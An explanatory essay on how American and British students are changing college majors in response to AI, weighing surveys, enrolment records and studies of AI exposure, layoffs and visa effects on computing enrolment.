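Both theories assume that students know roughly what graduates earn. In an experiment published in 2015, Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar tested this with nearly 500 undergraduates at New York University. They asked the students what graduates in different subjects earned, what the students themselves expected to earn and how likely they were to graduate in each subject. They then told the students the true average earnings and asked about their plans again.

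The students were substantially wrong about average pay, and many changed what they expected to earn themselves after seeing the facts. Higher expected pay made them more likely to choose a subject, but their tastes mattered more. People also tend to expect higher earnings in subjects they like, so a survey that only compares students' expected pay with their choices will exaggerate the effect of pay. The experiment was needed to avoid this problem.

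Students who are wrong about what accountants earn now may be just as wrong about how AI has affected accounting. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan and colleagues (2026) have registered a field experiment that gives undergraduates at a large American state university facts about AI and occupations. They plan to recruit 3,000 students and randomly assign about half to each of two groups. One group uses an interactive chart that ranks occupations by exposure to generative AI, and can ask a chatbot about the research. The other sees the same occupations grouped by first letter and talks to a chatbot that gives ordinary careers advice.

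The researchers will ask students about their plans and expectations before and after they see this material. They will then use university records to track the students' courses, declared subjects and graduation, and link the survey to data on their later jobs. This should show whether students who say they will change subject actually do so. The trial is due to run until April 2036. When it was registered in April 2026, it was listed as in development, with no results.

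Even a clear result may not show whether the students are anticipating AI's effects or reacting to them, because they will learn how AI has already changed occupations as well as how exposed each occupation is. Some may also mistake a high exposure score for a high risk of displacement.

### Colleges that expand too late

Colleges can lengthen the delay. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, a study of American four-year colleges, estimates that a 10 per cent rise in employers' demand for graduates in a subject leads to about 13 per cent more degrees in that subject, with a larger response over longer periods. Some of the extra teaching comes from staff outside the tenure track (the route to a permanent academic post), who are easier to hire quickly and to let go.

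New buildings for a growing subject can take years to open. In 2018, during the boom, Dartmouth College began planning a $200 million expansion of an existing building for computer science and other uses, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Work stopped for a time after builders dug a 70-foot hole more than ten feet from the right place. The building opened in 2022, the year after the number of students declaring computer science peaked at 263, and by 2026 that number had fallen to 212. Even without the delay, a student who started a four-year degree in a building planned in 2018 could hardly have graduated before the mid-2020s.

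Departments also hired late. Faculty members at several colleges told MarketWatch that they had rushed to recruit teachers when interest peaked around 2023 and now had too many. Colleges can stop renewing temporary contracts, but they cannot easily move a tenured computer scientist to another subject. If they let temporary staff go and students then return, departments may have to turn applicants away again, as they did in the 1980s. For now, the decline has brought some relief to Williams College in Massachusetts, which no longer has to drop large numbers of students from its introductory courses.

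Neumont University in Utah renamed itself the Neumont College of Computer Science in 2017 and went back to its old name in 2025. Its chief executive, Aaron Reed, says that falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage of graduates. Reed has an interest in attracting students, but the cobweb model would also predict a shortage if demand recovered as it did after 2001. If AI has permanently reduced the number of programmers that firms need, smaller classes could match supply to demand without causing a shortage.

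## What students say AI has done to their plans

Enrolment figures do not record why students choose a subject, so researchers have to ask them whether AI influenced the choice. In October 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a nonprofit that wants more Americans to study after high school, surveyed 3,801 college students in the United States. Forty-seven per cent said they had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their field of study because of AI, and 16 per cent said they had already changed it for that reason.

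The figures below come from Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* and Axios' *AI is making college students change majors*. An associate degree normally takes two years and a bachelor's degree four.

| Group | Had thought about changing | Had changed |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Studying for a bachelor's degree | 42% | 13% |
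| Studying for an associate degree | 56% | 19% |
| Technology students | 70% | 25% |
| Vocational students | 71% | 26% |

Just over half of business, humanities and engineering students had thought about changing majors because of AI. Health care and natural science students were the least likely to have done so, at 34 per cent each, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors*.

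The survey did not ask whether students had moved away from AI or towards it, so a programmer who switched to nursing and a historian who switched to machine learning would both have answered yes. Courtney Brown, a vice president at Lumina, says students are moving both into and out of technology (Shibu, 2026, *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors*).

The figures by field are easy to misread for the same reason. They group students by the field they were in when they answered. If a quarter of technology students had changed field because of AI, they had moved either into technology or between technology subjects. Anyone who had left technology would appear under their new field.

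Shibu also reports that 26 per cent of switchers moved into the social sciences, 17 per cent into business and 13 per cent into technology. This is consistent with the high share of switchers among technology students if few students study technology. About 600 people in the survey had changed field, so about 80 moved into technology, which would be a quarter of a group of 320. These figures don't show how many students left technology, or whether more left than joined.

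Some students also enrolled in college partly because of AI. About one in seven said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12 per cent cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. An 18-year-old who is worried about AI may therefore be more likely to enrol, even if they then avoid computer science.

### What students mean by a change

Some changes are small. Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old at Miami University in Ohio, switched from business analytics to marketing in 2026 because AI can now do the basic statistics and coding she was learning. *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) reports that she is keeping analytics as her second subject and plans a master's degree in it. Gallup's survey would count her as having switched, although she may end up with more training in analytics than she first intended.

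Burton Baecker, an accounting student at the University of California, Davis, noticed that AI could do much of his classwork and added finance to his degree, according to Axios' *The big college major rethink*. It is unclear how he should answer if asked whether he has changed his field.

Other students think AI threatens every field, so they see no reason to choose a safer one. Sammy White, who studies dramatic writing at New York University, told Axios that if AI was going to affect everything, he might as well pursue what he loved. Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, is considering a move to studio art on similar grounds. Their reasoning holds if the risk is the same in every field, but if AI spares some well-paid occupations for another 20 years, these choices would cost them a lot of income.

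It is also hard to know how many of the 16 per cent would have changed anyway. Brown points out that students have always changed subjects for many reasons, though she finds it startling that so many now name AI. A student who found statistics dull and also read about AI may give AI as the reason when a survey mentions it. Researchers could reduce this problem by first asking students whether they had changed, then having them explain why in their own words.

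The answers also don't cleanly separate what students expect from AI from their reactions to what has already happened. Gallup asked about AI's potential impact, which suggests a forecast. But Ben Aybar, who graduated in computer science from the University of Chicago in 2025, applied for about 50 jobs without getting an interview and then started a master's degree. Students in the year below who heard about this could be responding to it as much as to any prediction.

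### Who answers, and how the question sounds

Gallup recruited its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys. If it had picked 3,801 students at random, the 16 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in who gets picked, not for the possibility that students who join survey panels spend more time online and read more about AI than other students.

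Careless answers are another problem, and they distort estimates of rare behaviour most. If 10 per cent of students had really changed field, and one respondent in ten clicked yes or no at random, the survey would show 14 per cent. The same carelessness would hardly affect the 47 per cent figure for students who had thought about changing, because random clicking also produces a result close to half.

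A poll from the summer of 2026 produced a higher figure with a more leading question. Superhuman's *The AI Job Apocalypse Paradox* reports that 22 per cent of 2,000 American students had changed their major or concentration and 12 per cent had chosen a different career path. The question was whether they had acted to avoid a possible "job apocalypse", which the survey defined as a contraction in entry-level work as employers automate tasks or give them to AI. That wording may have made students who had changed subject for several reasons more likely to say yes.

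The two surveys drew on different panels and asked different questions, and Superhuman did not weight its results to match the student population, so the figures do not show that the share of switchers rose from 16 to 22 per cent in nine months. Superhuman, formerly called Grammarly, sells AI writing tools, and its report recommends that colleges build AI into their teaching.

Another of its results shows how loosely people answer such questions. Asked what they had done to avoid the job apocalypse, 34 per cent said they were pursuing a degree or an additional degree, but everyone in the survey was already in higher education. Some may have enrolled or stayed on because of AI, while others may have ticked that answer just because it was true of them.

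Most students may not expect AI to eliminate the jobs they are training for. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) surveyed about a quarter of Dartmouth College's undergraduates, and 84 per cent said that AI was changing jobs in their chosen field rather than eliminating them. These students are not typical of American students, however. Dartmouth (2026) reports that 74 per cent of them thought strong AI skills would be important for their careers, compared with 55 per cent in a weighted national sample. The 84 per cent figure does not contradict Gallup's result, because a student who expects jobs to change may still have good reason to switch courses. But it suggests that many students who switch are adjusting to a different kind of job rather than expecting to have none.

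Press reports sometimes count students who only considered changing their plans as having changed them. A SurveyMonkey (2026) poll with the business broadcaster CNBC found that 31 per cent of people enrolled in education had changed or considered changing their target industry because of AI. Stillman (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*, presents the same 31 per cent as students who had changed their career plans. Among all the workers in the poll, 10 per cent had changed their target industry and another 13 per cent had only considered it. If students split in the same proportion, about 13 per cent of them would have changed.

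The poll also found that 39 per cent of those in education had considered changing their field of study or coursework. A third of students thought AI had made a degree less worthwhile and 30 per cent thought it had made one more worthwhile, so the poll did not find a general loss of faith in college.

### British students

British results look much like the American ones. The careers website Prospects surveyed 710 of its users in November and December 2025, half of them at university and about a third still at school or college. Its report, *AI and Early Careers* (2026), found that 13 per cent had changed their career plans because of AI and another third had considered it. Men were again more likely than women to have changed their plans (17 per cent against 11).

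Prospects' *One in ten graduates change careers due to AI* (2025) reports an earlier survey of more than 4,000 students and graduates, in which the share among graduates was 11 per cent. The rise since then is small, and people who visit a careers website are probably more likely than others to be reconsidering their careers.

Unlike Gallup, Prospects asked people why they had changed their plans. *AI early career fears rise, but employers focus on evolution* (Tyler, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of those who had done so feared that AI would replace the job they wanted, and 57 per cent expected it to reshape the job. But 36 per cent had learned AI skills that influenced their plans, and 29 per cent had seen new opportunities. People could give more than one reason, and some evidently acted out of both fear and ambition.

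Among people who changed their plans, those who had wanted to work in technology, engineering, business or finance often stayed in the field and aimed for jobs that involve AI, while would-be translators and interpreters overwhelmingly switched to other fields. A survey that recorded only whether people had changed their plans would miss this difference.

These reasons come from only about 92 people (13 per cent of 710), and comparisons within that group are even less reliable. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of undergraduates who had changed plans feared replacement, compared with 73 per cent of employed people with postgraduate degrees. The employed group were much more likely to have been influenced by new AI skills (40 per cent against 14). But all five percentages given for the undergraduates match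 whole numbers of people out of 7, and all five for the postgraduates match whole numbers out of 15, so the comparison may involve as few as 22 people.

The Prospects report argues that students often overestimate how much AI will automate and how soon. Part of its evidence is that just over half of the 30 employers in the study expected entry-level hiring to stay about the same for three years. That should reassure someone who graduates next summer, but it is much less reassuring for a sixth-former who will finish university in 2030, because the forecast ends before they apply for their first job.

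### School pupils and parents

School pupils have the most freedom to change their plans, and the best evidence about them suggests that AI had changed few plans by 2025. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 computing students in the Netherlands in spring 2025, 86 of them at high school. The high-school pupils were asked whether they had considered studying computer science or a related subject, and whether the rise of generative AI had affected that decision. Of the 80 who answered, 79 per cent said it had made no difference. About 11 per cent said it had made them more inclined to study computing, and 10 per cent less.

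This question is less leading than Gallup's or Superhuman's because pupils could report a positive influence, a negative one or none. The answers also show how easily AI could be blamed for decisions made for other reasons. Twenty-two of the 80 pupils had once considered a computing degree but no longer did. Only about eight pupils reported a negative influence from AI, so at least 14 of the 22 must have lost interest for some other reason.

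However, 80 pupils are too few to rule out a substantial effect, and all of them had already chosen computing as an optional subject, so the survey missed anyone who had avoided computing because of AI. The survey also predates the most capable AI coding systems of 2026. The Dutch university students were more uneasy than the pupils, and 59 per cent of them agreed that they were worried about generative AI. One wrote that its rapid improvement "makes me feel like I'm studying in a risky field".

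Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, found that 59 per cent of American school pupils had talked with their parents about AI. Of those, 57 per cent (about a third of all pupils) had discussed its importance for future careers, while 83 per cent had discussed how it might affect the world. Forty-eight per cent of all pupils thought they would need to know how to use AI in their careers, a similar share to the year before.

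None of this shows how often parents steer their children away from a subject. Casey Evans, the interim dean of American University's business school, told Axios that families regularly ask about the college's links with employers and how many students get internships, but these are sensible questions in any uncertain job market, even without AI.

### Leaving college because AGI is coming

A few students expect AI to change far more than their choice of field. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left, worried that "I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). She thinks human extinction is the most likely result of the way companies are developing AGI. She had also hoped to meet people at the university who cared about AI safety, but was apparently disappointed. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*,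 which retells a Forbes article, she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return.

*No Fate But What We Make*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, also mentions Adam Kaufman, who stopped studying physics and computer science at Harvard to work at Redwood Research, an organisation that tries to prevent AI systems from deceiving people. The post describes a wave of students dropping out of Harvard and MIT, but it names only Blair and Kaufman and gives no count.

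The evidence that students leave college because they expect transformative AI is therefore anecdotal. Two people who found jobs in AI safety also tell us little about students who left for AI companies, or who dropped out in despair and found no such job. Reporters are less likely to hear about these students.

National surveys make a large exodus look unlikely, at least up to late 2025. Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) found that 33 per cent of enrolled students had considered stopping their studies in the previous six months. The share was 34 per cent in 2020 and 41 per cent in 2022, so it has not risen since chatbots became popular. The most common reasons were emotional stress, mental health and cost. But a few hundred departures from Harvard and MIT would not show up in such a survey, and fear of AI could be part of what students call stress.

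### Whether a short career is a reason to leave

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes an argument for leaving college. He said that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year in college takes a year off an already short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away.

The argument depends heavily on how much of the degree is left. In the earlier example, a year of study costs $45,000 in fees and lost wages, and the finished degree adds $25,000 to yearly pay. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a student with one year left would need about three years from now to recover the cost of finishing, and a student with two years left would need about six. If graduates' extra pay ended in four years, the first student would be better off financially staying, and the second leaving.

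But nobody knows when AGI will arrive. For the student with two years left, finishing loses about $42,000 if AGI ends the extra pay in four years, and gains about $461,000 if the extra pay lasts for a full 40-year career. If these were the only two possibilities, leaving would be the better bet only for someone more than about 92 per cent sure that AGI would arrive within four years.

A job offer can reverse this result. The calculation assumes that someone who leaves will earn what other non-graduates earn. If an employer will pay Kaufman as much now as it would after graduation, two more years of study cost him two years of that salary and add nothing to his pay. But if the employer closes or the work disappears, he will have to apply elsewhere without a degree.

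Some students who leave later go back. Gallup found that 69 per cent of people who had started a course and stopped had considered studying in the past two years, compared with 43 per cent of those who had never enrolled. But paying for a course is much harder than considering one, and cost was a more prominent reason among people who had left than among those only thinking about leaving.

Future pay is not the main consideration for someone like Blair, who fears extinction. If AGI arrives in four years and safety work must be done before then, two more years of study take half the available time. If AGI takes 15 years, a researcher who spends two of them learning mathematics may contribute more in the remaining 13. The case for leaving also depends on whether the person can already do useful work, and sincerely believing that AGI is near does not mean they can.

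As a compromise between leaving and spending years on broad study, a student could stay enrolled and follow the advice in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* to practise intensively with AI. In Superhuman's survey, 43 per cent of students were using AI to learn skills for the current job market, though their answers do not show how much they had learned.

### Who advises students, and what they gain

University leaders mostly advise students to stay and learn general skills. Christina Paxson, the president of Brown University, said at a Stanford panel in 2026 that nobody knows what students will need in 10 to 30 years. She thought communication and critical thinking were probably more important than learning to code in Java. Her advice fits the view that general skills make it easier to change occupation, but Brown sells a broad education and would lose fees if students left.

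Leah Belsky, who leads education at OpenAI, expects employers to look for critical thinking, leadership, collaboration and AI literacy. OpenAI benefits if colleges decide that every student must learn to use AI. Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Niche, which publishes reviews of schools and colleges, tells students to work hard at what interests them and what they are good at. Niche depends on people continuing to choose colleges.

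Advisers who expect AGI soon have interests too. People who run AI safety organisations need staff, and a student who leaves college to join them supports their view of how urgent the problem is. None of these interests makes the advice wrong, but a student can ask what each adviser would lose if the forecast behind it turned out to be false. A university president or a recruiter would lose very little compared with a 20-year-old who had given up a degree.

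Local advice can be just as uncertain. Some of Lawless's advisers told her that data scientists would be safe because they build the AI models, but the job reports she kept reading suggested otherwise. Brown says students are having to find their way "without a GPS" because advisers, professors and parents have no answers either.

Baecker sees no point in going into accounting if AI can do all the work, but Evans says accounting firms are still recruiting heavily and want more graduates than they can find. Evans, a business school dean, has an interest in saying so. If the claim is true, and other students leave accounting for the same reason as Baecker, those who stay may find it easier to get a job in the next few years, even if Baecker turns out to be right about the next 20.

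## What enrolment records show

The number of American students taking computing degrees kept rising for about two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In autumn 2025, computer science enrolment at four-year colleges was 8.1 per cent lower than a year earlier. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* calls this the largest one-year drop in any major since at least 2020.

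The figure comes from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects records from nearly all American colleges. The decline continued in spring 2026, when computing enrolment was down 8.4 per cent at four-year colleges and 11.2 per cent at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives these changes between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026:

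| | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total enrolment rose by 0.2 per cent, so students were choosing other subjects rather than leaving college in large numbers. If the preliminary figure is confirmed, the number of computing students at four-year colleges has fallen by about a fifth in two years.

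Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the 2024–25 fall in computer science enrolment at 11 per cent instead of 8.1. The 8.1 per cent figure covers all computer and information sciences, while the 11 per cent figure probably covers only computer science majors.

### New students and new graduates

The Computing Research Association surveys university computing departments every year and counts new students separately. The table covers 83 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025.

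| Computer science bachelor's degrees | 2025 | Since 2024 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New majors | 20,664 | −12.9% | +19% |
| All students | 122,555 | −4.1% | +27.7% |
| Degrees awarded | 32,266 | +12.8% | +48.5% |

A record number of computer science graduates were entering the job market just as fewer students were starting the subject. Most of the smaller 2025 intake will graduate around 2029.

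The fall in new majors depends on which departments and subjects are in the sample. Another part of the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers more departments and adds related subjects such as computer engineering. In that sample, new bachelor's majors rose by 1.2 per cent, but total enrolment was down 3.1 per cent. Total enrolment fell in both samples, but the 12.9 per cent fall in new majors may not apply to computing as a whole.

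Women left computer science faster than men. The number of women in the 83 departments fell by 6 per cent in 2025, after their share of students had risen for several years. In Gallup's survey, however, men were much more likely to say that AI had made them change field. Some of those men may have moved into computing, and some of the women may have left it for reasons other than AI.

At some universities, the number of computer science graduates has already fallen. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 per cent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). Most of those graduates would have started university just before ChatGPT came out and could still have changed major afterwards. MarketWatch (2026) reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in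 its final year and 34 in the year below.

### AI degrees and classes for everyone else

Five American colleges offered an AI major in 2021, and there are now at least 74 AI majors and 89 minors (smaller second subjects), according to Entrepreneur's *Colleges Want Students to Sign Up for Degree Programs*. The Banner reports that the number of AI majors grew by 36 per cent between December and June.

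Wider definitions of an AI programme give higher totals. *Mapping AI Programs In The U.S* (2026) describes a search of more than 560 colleges that found over 350 undergraduate AI programmes, including certificates and specialisms within other degrees. eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows* reports 193 AI bachelor's degrees in 2025, compared with 74 majors in the stricter count.

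These totals do not show how many students the programmes have. eWeek reports that the AI master's course at the State University of New York at Buffalo grew from five students in 2020 to 103 in 2024. The University of Tennessee's computer science course, by contrast, lost 117 undergraduates in 2025.

Students switching from computer science to AI degrees cannot easily explain the national decline either. The federal classification of subjects puts AI under computer and information sciences, so these students should still count towards the computing total.

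A fall in computer science majors can exaggerate the fall in the number of people learning about computing, because students who take only a few AI classes are not counted as majors. Faith Maeba, a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University, added a minor in AI because she thought it would help her stand out when she applied to graduate courses. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) also describes Northwestern University, where the number of new computer science majors has started to shrink but the department is teaching more students from other subjects. The department's chair, Samir Khuller, is trying to hire three more professors.

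Existing courses have changed less than the range of degrees on offer. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, examined course outlines from a group of mostly Texan universities. Fewer than 1 per cent mentioned AI tools before ChatGPT, and more than half had an AI policy by autumn 2025. But teachers reduced the weight of essays in final grades by only about a tenth. They had changed their grading much more when the pandemic stopped them teaching in person.

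### Whether students avoid exposed subjects in general

Because AI could affect subjects other than computing, Light compared 52 fields at 1,019 American colleges, counting the students in each course rather than in each major.

To measure AI exposure, Light took phrases such as "analyze data" and "write essays" from course descriptions. Each phrase got a score based on whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could at least halve the time similar tasks take at work. Statistics, data science and computer science had the highest exposure, followed by English and the social sciences.

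Light then used an event study, a method that tracks differences between groups before and after a known date. In simplified form, the calculation is

ln(N) = βₜ × exposure + usual size of the field + change in the whole college

N is the number of students taking courses in a field at one college. The coefficient βₜ is the extra change in year t, compared with 2022–23, for each standard deviation of exposure. The other two terms account for fields that are always large and for colleges that are growing or shrinking. The full version also accounts for differences between semesters.

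By 2025–26 the coefficient was about −0.015, or −1.5 log points. A log point is a change of 0.01 in a natural logarithm, or about 1 per cent for small changes. Suppose two fields one standard deviation apart in exposure each had 1,000 students at a college in 2022–23. If the less exposed field still had 1,000 three years later, the more exposed one would have about 985.

The paper is inconsistent about how large a standard deviation is. The introduction uses a standard deviation across occupations, described as roughly the gap between skilled trades and computer science. The method and the notes to the results use a standard deviation across the 52 fields, with the gap between sociology and computer science as the example. The second definition matches the calculation.

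The choice matters because exposure varies less across fields than across occupations. For example, if skilled trades and computer science were three field standard deviations apart, the estimate would imply a gap of 4.5 log points between them, not 1.5.

An event study is more convincing if the groups it compares had similar trends beforehand. Light found no significant link, on average, between exposure and enrolment growth before ChatGPT, but two highly exposed fields were moving in opposite directions. Computer science was growing rapidly while English was shrinking. Once computer science stopped growing, it no longer offset the decline in English, so the average could have turned negative even if AI played no part in ending the computing boom.

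Students may avoid a subject exposed to AI because they expect its skills to lose value, but they may also choose it because AI makes the coursework easier. These effects could partly cancel out. If AI is the cause, Light's negative estimate suggests that the first effect is stronger, but it doesn't show the size of either.

### The Goldman Sachs and Economic Innovation Group results

The bank Goldman Sachs scored more than 180 majors by displacement risk. For each major, it averaged its estimates of how likely AI was to displace people in the jobs that graduates aged 21 to 30 held in 2022–2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports that computer science and statistics were among the riskiest majors and pharmacy, nursing and education among the safest.

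Goldman found no significant link between a major's displacement risk and changes in its enrolment before the 2024–25 academic year. In 2025–26, enrolment weakened in the riskier majors. The decline was concentrated in majors whose graduates faced both a high displacement risk and weak recent job growth, according to the bank's note, which Durden (2026) quotes at length in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption*.

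Enrolment in those majors fell by just over 1 per cent on average, but by more than 10 per cent in both computer science and computer programming. In majors with low risk and strong job growth, such as health care and engineering, enrolment rose by about 3 per cent on average.

The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The Washington research organisation sorted 39 groups of degrees into fifths by how exposed their graduates' usual jobs are to AI. Enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2017. Those degrees also lead to the highest pay, which gives students a reason to keep choosing them.

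### Why the three analyses differ

| | Light | Goldman Sachs | Economic Innovation Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares 2025 with | 2022–23 | The year before | 2017, and the year before |
| Counts | Students in each course | Students in each major | Students in each major |
| Groups | 52 fields | Over 180 majors | 39 groups of degrees |
| Scores | Tasks taught in courses | Risk in graduates' jobs | Tasks in graduates' jobs |
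| Places engineering | Lower exposure | Lower risk | High exposure |

The disagreement is partly due to the choice of base year. The 83 departments in the Computing Research Association's table had 4.1 per cent fewer computer science students in 2025 than in 2024, but 27.7 per cent more than in 2020. A comparison with 2017 is weak evidence of whether students changed their minds in the last year, because it measures demand for exposed degrees over eight years that include most of the computing boom.

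How engineering is classified may matter even more. Suppose computer science, engineering and nursing have 100 students each, and a year later they have 92, 108 and 106. If engineering counts as exposed, total enrolment in the exposed subjects stays at 200. If it counts as safe, enrolment falls by 8 per cent in the exposed subject and rises by 7 per cent in the safe ones.

Engineering can reasonably be classified as either more or less exposed to AI. AI can help with many of an engineer's tasks, but Goldman thinks it is less likely to displace engineers than programmers. Students seem to agree with Goldman, since Moneywise reports that enrolment has grown by about 11 per cent in mechanical engineering and 14 per cent in electrical engineering. Sources also disagree about business, which Light places among the less exposed fields and the Economic Innovation Group places among the highly exposed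 ones.

The Economic Innovation Group also looked for a trend across all 39 groups of degrees between 2024 and 2025. The slope was −17.17 (standard error 8.97). Exposure scores run from 0 to 1, so a degree that scored 0.1 higher grew by about 1.7 percentage points less. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −35 to just above zero, so the result narrowly misses statistical significance and is weak evidence of a move away from exposed degrees.

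All three analyses are therefore consistent with a sharp fall in computing enrolment and, at most, a slight shift away from other exposed subjects. Light's estimate implies that computer science should have lost only about 1.5 per cent more students than sociology over three years, but the number of computing majors fell by 8.1 per cent in one year. Although Light counts courses, not majors, the gap is large enough to suggest that students are responding to something particular to computing.

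### Layoffs, visas and the end of a boom

One possible explanation is the job market for programmers, which weakened for reasons other than AI. America's Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 per cent in 2023, which made growth more expensive for technology firms to finance. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Students who watched these layoffs, and then saw older friends struggle to find work, could have turned away from computing by 2025 without making any forecast about AI.

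The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for three years among young workers both with and without degrees. Since graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is driving the rise. However, a general slump does not explain why students left computing while engineering enrolment grew. Layoffs at technology firms and fear of AI that writes software both explain this better.

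Visas mainly affect graduate enrolment. IIE's *Four Things To Know About the Fall 2025 Snapshot* reports that the number of foreign graduate students in the United States fell by 12 per cent in autumn 2025, while the number of foreign undergraduates rose by 2 per cent. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 figures, about 13 per cent of computer science undergraduates came from abroad. If a sixth of them had not enrolled, total undergraduate enrolment in computer science would have fallen by only about 2 per cent.

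For master's courses, the loss of foreign students could account for the whole decline. According to The PIE News, they make up 77 per cent of computer science master's graduates in the United States, and the number of new foreign master's students in all subjects fell by 19 per cent in autumn 2025. If computer science lost foreign students at that rate and enrolled as many Americans as before, its intake would shrink by about 15 per cent. In the Computing Research Association's larger sample, the number of new master's students fell by 15 per cent.

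The number of new foreign students had already fallen by 7.2 per cent in 2024–25, according to Higher Ed Dive. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) reports fewer foreign applications and offers for autumn 2026, with larger falls for master's courses than for doctorates. Universities agreed that applicants who turned down offers were worried about visas and cost.

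New limits on federal loans to graduate students may also have reduced their enrolment, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026). Master's enrolment across all subjects fell by 3.7 per cent in autumn 2026. The 10.4 per cent fall among graduate computing students is therefore much weaker evidence about AI than the fall among undergraduates.

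Computing had also become crowded. American colleges awarded about five times as many four-year computer science degrees in 2024 as in 2008. Growth that fast was likely to end eventually, as it had in earlier cycles. Gavin O'Malley, a college applicant from the Houston area, was put off computer science partly for reasons that don't depend on what he expects of future AI. Only the top students at his school were applying for it, and large technology firms were hiring less.

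Pierfrancesco Mei, the economist who led Goldman's analysis, suggests that students may be adjusting faster than in the past because AI's effects on jobs get so much attention. The figures do not clearly support this yet. After the technology bust of 2000, the number of new computer science majors fell by an average of roughly 10 per cent a year, close to the 12.9 per cent fall in 2025. Mei's argument will be stronger if the number keeps falling at least as fast as it did in 2025 for several more years.

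### Checking for anticipation

The timing of enrolment changes is a weak test of whether students are acting on a forecast, because software companies already use AI to write code. Goldman's results offer a partial substitute. Students acting on a forecast should avoid majors with a high displacement risk even when graduates still find jobs easily, but Goldman found that the decline was concentrated in majors where job growth was already weak.

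This pattern looks more like students reacting to the job market than anticipating AI. It could also mean that students ignore forecasts about AI until a poor job market makes them believable, in which case both the forecasts and the job market matter. The most useful figure would be the change in enrolment in high-risk majors with strong job growth, because students in those majors have little reason to leave except a forecast.

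The Economic Innovation Group's data on graduates make the reaction harder to explain. The share of young computer science graduates working in computing or mathematical jobs was less than one percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. But the group notes that graduates may stay unemployed while they look for work in their field rather than take a job outside it, such as managing a shop. Younger students would notice this unemployment even though it barely changed the mix of jobs that graduates held.

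Age is easier to check in principle. If students fear that programming jobs will disappear in ten or fifteen years, 18-year-olds should leave computing faster than people in their forties. The Clearinghouse has records of both age and major, so researchers could compare the two groups. They would need to separate people new to computing from those already partway through a course.

Computing enrolment fell by almost the same percentage at two-year and four-year colleges in autumn 2026. This is rough evidence against the prediction that people who expect programming to last only another decade might reject a four-year computing degree but still take a short course. Students may think that the jobs open to people with two-year qualifications will disappear first.

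It is not yet possible to tell from pay whether students are anticipating the end of programming jobs, because colleges produced a record number of computer science graduates in 2025. Even if students are now avoiding computing out of fear, this will not reduce the supply of new programmers much until about 2029. If pay for new programmers falls before then, that would not show whether students had been right to worry.

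### Students outside the United States

Evidence from other countries could help separate the effect of AI from American causes such as visa rules. In Britain, where universities report sharply rising demand for AI degrees, 56 per cent of students on AI courses in 2024–25 came from abroad. Two-thirds were on taught postgraduate courses, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flexibility needed’ to keep AI degrees relevant as demand soars*. The growth therefore depends heavily on foreign master's students, whose fees give universities a reason to promote these courses, and it is much weaker evidence of what British 18-year-olds choose.

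Studyportals, a company that lists degree courses around the world, reports in *Student subject choice trends* that interest in AI, cybersecurity and data science grew sharply between 2019 and 2026. Interest in philosophy and literature also grew. The company thinks students want more specific courses, whether in machine learning or classical studies.

This growth is hard to reconcile with students generally avoiding subjects exposed to AI, since literature involves a lot of writing and data science a lot of coding. But looking at a course online is much easier than enrolling in it. The period also starts three years before ChatGPT, so some of the growth may be unrelated to recent AI.

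### Health care and skilled trades

In spring 2026, health enrolment among American undergraduates rose for the third year in a row, by between 6 and 7.1 per cent depending on the type of course. Health jobs are at low risk of displacement and have also grown strongly in recent years, so the increase doesn't show which of these attracted students. Enrolment may also understate demand, because nursing schools have limited places.

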